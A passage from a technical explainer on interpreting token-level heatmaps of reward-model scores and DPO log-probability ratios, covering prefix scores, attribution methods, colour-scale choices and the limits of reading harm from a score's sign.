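| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.9% |
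| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 92.5% | 84.7% |

The ordinary reward models were right 84% to 94% of the time on whole responses but only 48% to 60% on first halves, compared with 50% for guessing. The last column shows that the first halves contain enough evidence to do better, since coherent models given the same halves were right far more often. In the ordinary Llama-based model, the score typically jumped by about 3 points at each token. A 3-point gap between two finished responses would predict that 95% of labelers prefer the higher-scoring one.

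Using changes in a reward model's prefix score as a training signal can make a policy worse. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in several ways and compared its answers with reference answers. The trained model won 37% of comparisons when every token in a response got the same credit, and 13% when credit followed the changes in an ordinary reward model's prefix score.

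### Training the earlier scores

Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modelling, keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds two terms for each response:

lookahead = sum over earlier tokens of (prefix score − final score)²

smoothness = sum over earlier tokens of (prefix score − next prefix score)²

In both terms, training treats the later score as a fixed target, so earlier scores move towards later ones and neither term pulls the final score towards the earlier ones. The lookahead term has a weight of 0.01 and the smoothness term a weight of 0.1. The method needs no new labels or changes to the network's design.

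Because the lookahead term uses squared error, it is smallest when each prefix score equals the expected final score, given the text so far. Suppose the same opening appears many times in the data, and the finished responses score 4 half the time and −2 the other half. The number with the smallest average squared distance from 4 and −2 is their mean, 1, so the term is smallest when the opening scores 1. The smoothness term leads to the same result step by step. The score before the last token becomes the average of the possible final scores, the score before that becomes an average of those averages, and so on back to the start.

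These are also the two standard targets for value functions, the networks that predict future reward in reinforcement learning. Nikulkov therefore used one frozen coherent model both to score finished responses and to predict those scores partway through a response. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and the resulting policy scored similarly on a separate reward model.

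A token map can look smooth and still be inaccurate. With the smoothness term alone, at the weight used in the main experiments, the mean squared jump between tokens in the Llama-based model fell from 7.98 to 0.05, but accuracy on first halves rose only from 53% to 61%.

In the clearest example, the user asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response is "0,1,1,2,3,5,10,13,21,34", with 10 in place of 8. The ordinary model's prefix scores fluctuate throughout. The coherent model's score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. Its score also falls when a response continues to an eleventh number.

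ProcessBench tests how well such drops locate errors in general, using mathematical solutions in which a model must find the first wrong step. A coherent model trained on mathematical data had an average F1 score (which combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions) of 44.9 out of 100. The same method trained on general preference data scored 23.7, and a much larger model trained on step-by-step labels scored 78.3. A sharp drop is a reason to check a step, but steps without drops need checking too.

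The scores are also only approximate expectations. Nikulkov found that coherent models start too low on responses that labelers preferred and too high on those they rejected. Even perfect predictions would show this pattern, because sorting responses by the eventual winner uses information from the end of the text. Stronger evidence of error is that the current score was positively correlated with the change still to come, so final scores tended to be more extreme than the prefix scores predicted. The score also often jumps at the end-of-text token, because until then the response could still add something wrong or useful. Many displays hide that token, so the visible changes don't add up to the final score.

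The method helps more on some text than on other text. A coherent model trained on the 80,000 pairs was 85% accurate on first halves of responses from the same dataset, but 58% accurate on first halves from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. It was only 63% accurate on whole responses from that second dataset, so most of the shortfall is because the reward model itself generalises poorly.

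### What a repaired map shows

Each change on a coherent model's map is a revision of the expected final score, and its size depends on how predictable the token was as well as how good it was. Suppose 90% of continuations take a good turn and end with a score of 2, while 10% take a bad turn and end at −7. The expected score beforehand is 1.1. The good token raises it by 0.9 and the bad one lowers it by 8.1. Weighted by probability, the changes across possible next tokens average to zero, so even a good response will usually show some red.

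An offensive word can also get almost no colour when the words before it have already made it likely. If an insult nearly always follows "You absolute", the score falls at "absolute", and the insult changes the score little.

Harmless words can lower the score too, so a drop on the map does not mean that a word is harmful. Nikulkov scored several correct answers to a question about the capital of Italy. In "It is Rome", the score falls over the first two words and rises sharply at "Rome", because the reward model gives direct answers higher scores. In "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", the score falls when the sentence continues after the answer, then partly recovers once the addition proves to be true.

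The expected score of a partial response also depends on who continues it. For Nikulkov's models, that is in effect whoever wrote the training responses. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three answers that score 6, 4 and −6. The best and worst answers share an opening, and the middle one starts differently. If the language model is equally likely to continue the shared opening into the best or the worst answer, that opening has an expected score of 0. The other opening has an expected score of 4, although it can't lead to the best answer.

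The colours can even swap if the writer changes, even though the text and the final scores stay the same. If the language model chooses each opening half the time, the expected score at the start is 2, so the opening of the best answer shows a change of −2 and the other shows +2. With a more skilled writer who always finished the first opening well, the expected scores after the two openings would be 6 and 4. The expected score at the start would then be 5, and the changes would be +1 and −1.

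Rashid and colleagues argue that a prefix should instead get the score of its best possible continuation. Under that rule the score can never rise as the text goes on, because every prefix already has the score of its best ending. A drop would mean that the best reachable answer had become worse, which is closer to the everyday idea of a mistake. But the best ending may be one that hardly any model would write, such as a retraction of everything said so far.

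The 2024 paper's remedy, training on partial responses, produces yet another quantity. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in a pair to the same length and gave the shortened versions the full pair's label. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores becomes the log-odds that the full response from one prefix beats the full response from the other. The opening whose endings score 4 or −2 has an expected final score 1 point higher than a rival certain to score 0, but its chance of winning is only 55%, which gives a difference of 0.2 between the prefix scores. A map's caption should therefore name the training method as well as the model.

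### Changing words and rescoring

Another way to find out which words matter is to change them and score the complete response again. Both responses answer the same prompt, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the offset and leaves a gap that can be checked against labelers' choices. Every such method compares a word with a possible replacement.

| Method | What stands in the word's place |
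|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing, which often leaves a broken sentence |
| Masking | A marker that means "something is missing" |
| Plausible replacement | Another word that fits the context |
| Contrastive explanation | A rewritten response that is better or worse in one named respect |
| Gradient with a null token | A token with little content, such as padding |
| Gradient times embedding | A list of zeros, which corresponds to no token |
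| Gradient against the policy's average | A blend of the tokens the policy might have written |

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the first three for language models, and they also apply to reward scores. They need no access to the network's internals, but they take at least one extra scoring pass per token.

A word's measured influence can depend on what replaces it. Suppose the reply "Check with a pharmacist first…" scores −3.2. It scores −3.1 with "doctor" in place of "pharmacist", −5.0 with "friend", and −6.5 with the word deleted. Subtracting each of these from the original score gives "pharmacist" an influence of −0.1, 1.8 or 3.3. The reward model hardly distinguishes a pharmacist from a doctor here, but it scores a pharmacist well above a friend. The figure for deletion mixes the loss of the advice with the penalty for bad grammar.

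Deleting or masking tokens can also produce inputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated kind of edit and the model's training included inputs edited that way. Reward models learn from complete, mostly fluent responses, so attributions based on masking fail the second condition unless developers also trained the model on masked text.

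A token map made by changing one word at a time misses words that can substitute for each other. If a reply recommends both a pharmacist and a doctor, removing either one may not change the score, even though removing both lowers it by 3 points. The map would then show no effect for either word.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, reject random changes to words or tokens because these often don't produce meaningful sentences. They start with a pair of responses that the reward model has ranked. GPT-4o picks out the words relevant to one of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, verbosity or correctness. It then rewrites the higher-scoring response to be worse on that attribute, or the lower-scoring one to be better. If the ranking flips, the rewrite is called a counterfactual, and the attribute probably mattered to the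 ranking. If the ranking stays the same, the rewrite is called a semifactual.

Two reward models favoured a response that withheld information about a phone number over one that tried to trace its owner. Rewriting the favoured response to be less appropriate or less assertive flipped the first model's ranking. The second model's ranking flipped only when the rewrite made the response less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had the more trustworthy basis for its choice, which the original scores could not have shown. In another comparison, about betting on dog fights, adding disrespectful language to the better response raised its score.

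The method doesn't always find a counterfactual. It found one for both responses in 69% of pairs in a dataset about harmlessness, and in 33% of pairs in a dataset of longer responses. A rewrite meant to change one attribute can also change length or tone, so each flip should be checked with a second rewrite that changes only the suspected wording.

### Attribution by gradients

Scoring a 500-token response again for every token is slow. Gradient methods estimate all the effects at once. A network represents each input token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the score changes as each of those numbers moves. The estimated effect of replacing a token's embedding e with a baseline embedding e₀ is

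influence ≈ gradient · (e − e₀),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This takes one pass forwards and one backwards through the network. It is accurate for small movements, but swapping one token for another is a large one.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four baselines in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*. They trained a language model on mathematics, using influences from a process reward model to divide credit among tokens, and measured its average accuracy on seven benchmarks. Giving every token in a step equal credit produced 50.6%. Dividing credit by influence produced 53.8% with the padding token as baseline, 52.5% with the average of the vocabulary, 51.4% with zeros and 50.3% with the end-of-turn token. They suggest that the end-of-turn token did worst because it marks the response as complete,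 and completeness is part of what the reward model judges.

The 53.8% accuracy came from using only the size of each token's influence, ignoring whether it pushed the score up or down. Including the sign lowered accuracy to 52.6%. Wu and colleagues suspect an imbalance between the positive and negative terms. Whatever the cause, their results support shading tokens by strength of influence more than coloring them red and green by direction.

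*Grad2Reward* (2026) multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself, which is the same formula with zeros as the baseline. It applies this to a language model acting as judge, then turns the results into positive shares that add up to one. Unless the shares are all equal, some tokens will stand out on the map, even if none of them had much effect on the judge.

Hu and colleagues compare each token with the probability-weighted average of the candidates the policy could have written at that point. They give more credit to tokens where the planned update should raise the reward. The trained model won 50% of comparisons, up from 37% with equal credit. Shuffling the same weights among the tokens of each response lowered the win rate to 33%, so it mattered which tokens got more credit. The padding-token method won 36%, no better than equal credit, so its advantage in mathematics did not carry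 over to this chat setting.

These experiments test whether attributions help training, so they give indirect evidence that a map is right. More direct tests change the text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* lists several, including removing tokens in order of importance, keeping only the most important ones, and checking whether the attributions predict the effects of random changes. For a gradient map, someone can replace the 20 most strongly coloured tokens and 20 pale ones with plausible alternatives, rescore the response each time, and compare the actual score changes with the map's estimates.

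The check is worth doing because even an exact calculation can fail it. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) split the scores of two 8-billion-parameter reward models exactly into contributions from their internal components. The contributions did not predict the effect of replacing a component's output with its output on another response. The average rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03. That experiment concerned layers of the network instead of words, but it shows that numbers that add up exactly to a score may not identify its causes.

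### Choosing the colours

**The legend should state the midpoint.** On a level map, the neutral colour usually marks a score of zero, which is arbitrary. Subtracting 1.25 from all of Lambert's scores would turn "love", "the" and "like" negative without affecting any comparison between responses. Change maps and edit maps have a natural midpoint, where adding or replacing the token leaves the score unchanged. The legend also has to say what the two colours stand for. In Hu and colleagues' maps, orange marks tokens that training reinforces and blue marks tokens that it suppresses. The colour depends on whether the whole response scored above or below its group, and only the shade varies from word to word. In one poor answer, "Google" is blue because the answer guessed a search engine from too few clues, so the colour is not evidence that mentioning Google generally lowers the score.

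**All the texts in a comparison should share one colour range.** Plotting software often stretches the colours to fit the largest value in each text, so a text whose biggest drop is 0.02 looks as alarming as one whose biggest drop is 8. The legend should show the range and note any values beyond it. Different reward models may need different ranges. On the safety pairs that Nadaf tested, the average gap between the two responses was 9.4 points for one model and 0.10 for the other, so a range that suits the first would leave the second almost blank. Where labels make it possible to fit a temperature for each model, dividing each model's values by its temperature puts both in the same unit.

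Single tokens are often too small a unit. A word may span several tokens, and Nikulkov suggests combining noisy token-level changes by sentence or step. On a change map, the changes within a sentence add up to the prefix score at its end minus the prefix score just before it began.

**A token map should be shown with a control text.** This should be an ordinary response to the same prompt, of similar length, mapped in the same way and on the same range. It shows how much colour the method produces when there is nothing to find. In Lambert's example the score fell by 2.56 at "walk", so a drop of 2.5 at a suspicious word in another response from that model would be unremarkable. A shuffled copy of the map is also a useful control. If a colleague who doesn't know which copy is real can explain the shuffled colours just as easily, the explanation of the original deserves little trust.

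## Reading a map of log-probability differences

A second kind of token map can be made without a reward model, by taking two language models, usually an assistant and the model it started from, and subtracting one model's log-probability for each token from the other's. Unlike an ordinary reward model's prefix scores, these differences have a definite meaning at every token, at least for a perfectly trained assistant. But the sign of their average depends on who wrote the text, and the largest differences are often on tokens that neither model would ever write.

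### Three quantities that get the same colours

Suppose a reference model and a tuned model give the words of a short reply the made-up probabilities below. Each word counts as one token, and the KL coefficient β is 0.1.

| Token | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Tuned log-probability | Log-ratio | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 0.05 | 0.20 | −1.61 | +1.39 | +0.14 |
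| with | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.36 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| a | 0.30 | 0.15 | −1.90 | −0.69 | −0.07 |
| pharmacist | 0.10 | 0.20 | −1.61 | +0.69 | +0.07 |
| first | 0.08 | 0.08 | −2.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole reply | | | −8.00 | +1.54 | +0.15 |

The quantities in the last three columns are all shown as heatmaps. The log-probability measures how predictable a token was for one model. It is never above zero, so whoever makes a red-and-green heatmap of it has to choose a midpoint. The log-ratio compares two models and has a natural midpoint at zero, where both give the token the same probability. Multiplying the log-ratio by β converts it into units of reward without changing the colours.

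The choice of column changes which word stands out. "First" has the lowest log-probability in the reply, but its log-ratio is zero because tuning did not change its probability. Only "a" has a negative log-ratio, perhaps because the tuned model writes "your pharmacist" more often.

The third column is easy to get wrong because papers use β differently. Christian and colleagues multiply the reward by β in the formula for the optimal policy, which makes β the reciprocal of the KL coefficient. But they also multiply the log-ratio by β to get a reward, and the two formulas agree only if β is 1. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, multiplying the log-ratio for "Check" by the coefficient gives 0.14, and multiplying it by the reciprocal gives 13.9. The two results would look the same on a map that scales its colours to fit the data.

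### Why a low log-probability is not disapproval

A language model's log-probability for a word depends partly on how common the word is. "Doctor" is more common than "physician", so it will usually get the higher probability in the same sentence, even though swapping the words doesn't change the advice.

Longer answers also tend to have lower log-probabilities. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 50-token answer has a log-probability of −25 and a 300-token answer has −150. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect but favors padded answers, since predictable filler raises the average.

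When people can phrase a meaning in many ways, its probability is divided among the phrasings. Suppose an assistant answers a question with some form of yes 60% of the time, using four wordings equally often, and with the same "No" the other 40%. Each wording of yes has a log-probability of −1.90 and "No" has −0.92, so the most probable single reply is "No", even though the assistant usually answers yes.

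Tokenisation has a similar effect within a word or phrase. The first piece of an unusual word is hard to predict, but the remaining pieces are almost certain. Jiang, Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in longer mistakes in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They had a language model correct rejected responses with as few changes as possible, so that the replaced words marked the errors. During training, the first token of a wrong passage typically had a low probability and the later tokens had notably higher ones. A map of log-probabilities would therefore mark where an error starts and leave the rest pale.

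Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) present the clearest case against reading low probability as disapproval in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained a one-billion-parameter model on puzzles about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the correct route than for an incorrect one in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model never produced a correct route when it had to write one itself.

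These results are compatible because the implicit reward depends on how much a probability changed, not on how large it is. Razin and colleagues prove that a language model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct answers rises by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If that probability started at one in a trillion, a thousandfold increase would raise it only to one in a billion.

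### What a token's log-ratio means at the optimum

For whole responses, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out the equivalent for single tokens. Let the state s be the prompt and the text so far, let a be the next token, and let s′ be the text with a added. V(s) is the most that any policy can expect to gain from s onwards, counting future reward minus the KL penalty, and it is zero once the text has ended. The optimal policy is then

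π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)) / β),

where r(s,a) is any reward that arrives with the token, and

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) · exp((r(s,a) + V(s′)) / β),

with the sum running over the vocabulary, makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, or how much the token improves the prospects. Summing the advantages over a response cancels the intermediate values of V and leaves the total reward minus V at the prompt.

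In the simplified example with two possible replies about ibuprofen, the reply that recommends a pharmacist has a log-ratio of +0.97 with β = 1. If its first word is "Check", that word gets the whole +0.97 and every later word gets zero, because only one reply remains possible after "Check". The word "pharmacist" gets no colour, although it may be the reason labelers liked the reply.

Like the maps from coherent reward models, these maps show revisions of a forecast. The coherent model's forecast is the average outcome, whereas V assumes an optimal policy that can steer towards good endings, subject to a penalty set by β. This difference can reverse the colours. In the earlier example, the best and worst answers, scoring 6 and −6, share an opening, and an answer scoring 4 has a different opening. Suppose the reference model chooses each opening half the time and is equally likely to follow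 the shared opening with either ending.

| Quantity | Shared opening | Other opening |
|---|---|---|
| Change in expected score | −2 | +2 |
| β × log-ratio, with β = 10 | −1.2 | +1.1 |
| β × log-ratio, with β = 1 | +0.45 | −0.85 |

With a high β, the policy has to stay close to the reference model, so an opening that often leads to the worst answer is a bad start. Lowering β lets the policy finish that opening well nearly every time, which makes it the better opening even though the answers and their rewards are the same in every row.

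A log-ratio also can't show at which token the reward was given. Because of potential shaping, a reward given at "pharmacist" and the same reward given at the end of the reply produce identical log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any token-level reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent in log-ratio form. The log-ratio is therefore one convenient member of a large family of token rewards that all predict the same preferences.

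They also tried the idea on text, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs through its implicit reward. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers took a correct summary, changed "38k" to "250k" and "entry level" to "management", then coloured both versions by β times the log-ratio. The colours changed at the two false statements but little elsewhere, even between the first error and the second.

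The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies. They inserted the errors themselves, so they knew where to look. A salary of 250,000 is also improbable in that context, and subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes only the improbability common to both models. A useful control would be an edit that is equally improbable but true.

Jiang and colleagues reached a less favourable view from a different example, in which the prompt asked for the first of five numbers after sorting them in descending order. The DPO model gave lower values to a few wrong tokens, including "13", but its values were otherwise almost uniform and didn't highlight the phrases that distinguished the good answer from the bad one. They were presenting a rival method, and this is also a single example. The two cases show that these maps sometimes locate errors, but two cases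 are too few to tell how often.

### The average sign depends on who wrote the text

The tuned model's log-ratios against the reference model are, on average, zero or positive on text the tuned model generates and zero or negative on text the reference model generates. This holds at every position and for every subject, whether the text is kind, cruel or nonsense.

The proof uses the fact that ln u is never greater than u − 1. At any point in a text, let π(a) and π_ref(a) be the two models' probabilities for token a. The average log-ratio over tokens drawn from the reference model is

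Σ π_ref(a) ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) ≤ Σ π_ref(a) (π(a)/π_ref(a) − 1) = Σ π(a) − Σ π_ref(a) = 0.

Swapping the models' names gives Σ π(a) ln(π_ref(a)/π(a)) ≤ 0, and reversing the sign gives

Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) ≥ 0.

The average log-ratio over the tuned model's replies is the KL divergence of π from π_ref, and the average over the reference model's replies is minus the KL divergence of π_ref from π. In the two-reply example, where the log-ratios are +0.97 and −0.53, these averages are +0.26 and −0.23.

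Suppose someone trains a model to insult people and maps its output against the original model. The insults will be green on average, because the new model wrote them. The original model's polite replies will be red on average on the same kind of map. These results show that the models differ, but they are not evidence of what a developer's reward favoured. The pattern holds only for averages over random samples from the two models, so a single text can be either colour, and so can the average for text by a person or a third model.

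Rafailov and colleagues use the rule to explain why the log-ratios of preferred responses often fall during DPO training, even though the method is supposed to favour those responses. Developers commonly train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses, so these resemble its own samples. All the log-ratios start at zero, and once the two models differ, the average over the reference model's samples must be negative. In the researchers' summarisation experiment, the averages for preferred and rejected responses both fell, while the gap between them grew. When they skipped the imitation step, the average for preferred responses stayed above zero. A response can therefore be red overall even if labelers preferred it and it has a higher implicit reward than the rejected response.

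*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) converts the log-ratios of tokens in rejected responses into "risk scores", for example by replacing negative values with zero. It treats unusually high scores as signs of unsafe or low-quality text, but a high score shows only that the current model is more likely than the reference model to write that token at that point. Relabelling the log-ratio as a "risk score" makes this easier to overlook.

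Ji and Wan set the cut-off for high risk at the median score in the response plus a multiple of the median distance from that median. If more than half the tokens have log-ratios of zero or below, both medians are zero, so the cut-off is zero too. The formula then selects every token, because it includes scores equal to the cut-off. Ji and Wan report that training with these scores improves results on safety and helpfulness benchmarks, but those benchmarks measure the finished model's performance and don't test whether the selected tokens were harmful.

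The simplest way to limit the effect of authorship is to compare texts by the same writer. If a tuned model wrote both a suspicious reply and an ordinary one, authorship shifts both averages in the same direction, though not necessarily by the same amount. Someone with access to both models can also subtract the writer's average log-ratio at each position, so that a token's colour shows whether its log-ratio was high or low among the tokens that could have appeared there.

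### Improbable tokens and the mixture-weighted log-ratio

People also use log-ratios to rank every token that could come next, to find how two models differ. The top of such a list is often junk, because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of very improbable tokens, and small errors in their probabilities can produce large ratios. A token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ has a log-ratio of ln 1,000, or 6.9, while one that rises from 0.10 to 0.40 has a log-ratio of only ln 4, or 1.4. Yet the first token would still appear only about once in a billion attempts, while the second would appear in 40% of attempts instead of 10%.

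Christian and colleagues deal with this by weighting each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. For probabilities p and q, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

The rare token now scores ½ × 1.001 × 10⁻⁹ × 6.9, or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. The common one scores ½ × 0.5 × 1.39, or about 0.35, a hundred million times as much. Swapping the two models changes the sign of every score and reverses the ranking. The weighting also counts the two models' probabilities equally. The scores sum over the vocabulary to half the difference between the two KL divergences, so the total can be positive or negative.

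To test the measure, the researchers altered a small version of Gemma 2 in a known way, so they knew what a comparison with the original should find. They chose ten words related to authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", and trained the model to answer 36 questions about the greatest or best thing in the world with those words. On nine similar questions held out from training, the altered model always answered with one of the ten words. The researchers then compared it with the original using eight measures, including the plain log-ratio and versions that ignore changes below a minimum probability or apply various weights.

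When the test questions used the same chat formatting as the training questions, four of the eight measures put all ten words in the top ten. When the formatting differed, the mixture-weighted version and a version weighted only by the altered model's probability performed equally well. The researchers chose the mixture because it treats the two models symmetrically.

The test shows that the measure can detect a deliberate change, but this change was easy to detect. After 50 passes of training on 360 question-and-answer pairs, the ten words had displaced every other answer. Any measure that gives probable tokens more weight is well suited to detecting such a large change in the most probable tokens. The experiment doesn't show how well the measure would detect a subtle shift, or one spread over many words.

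The researchers also compared the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B on the question about the greatest thing ever. A positive score means that Llama is more likely than Gemma to write the token. The table shows the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 85,517 tokens ranked.

| Rank | Token | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freedom | 0.504 |
| 2 | That | 0.295 |
| 3 | Un | 0.143 |
| 4 | Cur | 0.075 |
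| 85,514 | Life | −0.039 |
| 85,515 | Hope | −0.048 |
| 85,516 | Love | −0.386 |
| 85,517 | Two asterisks (bold type) | −0.506 |

Apart from the formatting mark, the ranking runs from "Freedom" to "Love", and the same two words are at the ends of the list when larger Gemma models replace the small one. The result fits a wider study of values in the two model families, but much in the table has nothing to do with values. The lowest score reflects Gemma's tendency to start its answer in bold, and the comparison leaves out whatever word follows the asterisks. "Cur" is probably the start of "Curiosity", and "Lib" and "Wis", a little further down, look like the starts of "Liberty" and "Wisdom". If one model's tokeniser splits a word that the other keeps whole, the two models can give the whole word the same probability and still give its first piece different probabilities.

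Weighting also changes what the number measures. The unweighted log-ratio, multiplied by β, is the reward that would turn one model into the other, and by that standard the junk token does have the higher reward. The weighted version shows where the models' behaviour visibly differs. Weighted scores aren't rewards, so their differences can't be converted into preference probabilities, and a response's token scores don't add up to the response's score.

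Weighting by probability can hide rare changes that matter. Suppose tuning raises the probability that a reply begins with a particular dangerous instruction from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The log-ratio is 4.6, but the weighted score is only 0.0002. Over a billion such conversations, replies that begin this way would rise from about 1,000 to about 100,000. For finding rare failures, the plain log-ratio, with the list restricted to tokens that matter, is therefore more useful than the weighted score.

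### How stable and accurate the colours are

Adding up log-ratios over long stretches of text gives fairly reliable results. On the preference pairs Nikulkov used to test ordinary and coherent reward models, implicit reward models trained with DPO identified the preferred response from first halves alone 74% to 80% of the time, while ordinary reward models did little better than guessing. On whole responses, the implicit models were right 78% to 84% of the time, which was worse than ordinary models at every size. Increasing the size of the implicit models improved their accuracy on first halves only slightly, from 74% with 0.6 billion parameters to 78% with 32 billion.

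A first half can contain hundreds of tokens, so this is weak evidence about the colour of any one of them. In all but one of Nikulkov's implicit models, a typical token moved the running total by less than 0.1 points, while the total was typically 2 to 4 points from its final value. The preference signal is therefore the sum of many small contributions, which agrees with the nearly uniform colours that Jiang and colleagues saw. On ProcessBench, an implicit reward model trained on mathematical data scored 43.2 out of 100, slightly below the coherent model and far below the model trained on step-by-step labels.

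The tokens with the strongest colours also change during training. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and tracked the log-ratios in 200 examples over 15 checkpoints. Only 56% of the tokens with the largest values early in training were still among the largest at the end. If the group is the top fifth of tokens, as in their plots, chance would give an overlap of 20%, so some of the pattern persisted.

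They also measured how much each token's value fluctuated over the second half of training. It fluctuated most where the reference model was unsure what came next (rank correlation 0.86). Many words are plausible at such points, and small changes in the tuned model shift probability among them. A strong colour is therefore less reliable on the first word of a sentence, where a writer has many options, than in the middle of a fixed phrase. The fluctuations of neighbouring tokens were almost unrelated. If they are independent, summing over 100 tokens multiplies the noise by only ten but a consistent signal by a hundred. This would help explain why half a response is informative even though a single word is not.

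Earlier researchers had found that DPO's implicit reward sometimes gives great weight to punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reflects an early stage of training, because the ranking of tokens moves closer to the final ranking as training continues. But late checkpoints in a run will usually resemble the last one, whether or not the final ranking is right. The explanation would be more convincing if several runs with different random seeds ended with the same tokens ranked highest.

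Even a stable colour may reflect a reply's particular wording rather than its meaning. Razin and colleagues trained implicit and ordinary reward models to score replies that agreed with a statement higher than replies that disagreed, using four fixed wordings of each. Both kinds of model ranked those wordings perfectly. When the researchers rephrased the replies, the ordinary models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

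This can happen because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one. Suppose training raises "Yes" from 30% to 60% and lowers "No" from 30% to 5%. If "Certainly" falls from 20% to 10% to offset the rise in "Yes", and "Nope" rises from 10% to 20% to offset the fall in "No", their log-ratios are −0.69 and +0.69. A map would then show "Yes" in green and "Certainly" in red, though both express agreement. An ordinary reward model is less likely to score them so differently, because it computes the score from a hidden state, where sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar representations.

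The weakness is smaller with realistic training data, and it doesn't appear everywhere. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on six language models and measured how often each ranked pairs of responses correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | Rephrased or translated chat | 67% | 60% |
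| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

Implicit models trained on chat did better than ordinary ones on mathematics and code, and the researchers have not established why. The implicit models' largest failure is in the fifth row, where the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. They did barely better than guessing there.

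To test whether a map of log-ratios supports a conclusion about an idea, a reader can write the passage in five or six different ways, compute the total log-ratio of each version, and compare these totals with those of equally varied versions of a passage that expresses the opposite idea. If the two sets of totals overlap heavily, the colours on the original map came from the passage's wording, not its idea.

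## Judging harm from a score

The sign of a reward score can indicate whether a text is harmful only if zero has a defined meaning. Comparisons between responses don't define it, so developers have to do so with assessments of individual responses, such as safety labels or ratings. Even then, someone has to measure how often classifying texts by sign gives the wrong answer.

### Two misreadings of the sign

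Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an email that impersonates a bank to steal people's passwords. A reward model scores three replies at 1.8, 0.3 and −1.1. All three are working scam emails, and the best-written one scores highest. Someone posts that email with the caption "The score is positive, so the model approves of this harmful text."

The comparisons behind the score support only the claim that labelers would prefer this email to the other two. A harmful answer can score highest when the others are worse, and subtracting 3 from every score under this prompt would turn 1.8 into −1.2 without changing any prediction. A better test is to score a plain refusal of the same request. If the refusal scores 4.0, the reward model predicts that 90% of labelers would choose it over the best email. If it scores −0.4, the model predicts that 90% would choose the email, and the person who wrote the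 caption has found a real fault.

Nothing is flagged until someone chooses a cut-off and writes a rule, so a negative score does not by itself mean that a response was flagged. The reply about ibuprofen that recommends asking a pharmacist scored −3.2, and it is good advice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its best reward model gave the responses in RewardBench scores from −33.5 to 2.7. A response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

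Labelers often know when both answers are bad. Wang and colleagues let their labelers mark a pair "neither response is valid", an absolute judgment that a comparison lacks, but removed these judgments before training.

### Safety labels that fix zero

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a cost model that gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Crowdworkers marked each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and as unsafe otherwise. They also compared pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A separate reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons.

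Comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while another answers in full. The full answer ranks higher on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness, so a high score from a helpfulness model is not evidence that the response is safe.

For each pair, the cost model's loss is

loss = −log σ(C_more − C_less) − log σ(s_more · C_more) − log σ(s_less · C_less),

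where C_more and C_less are the costs of the more and less harmful response, and s is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

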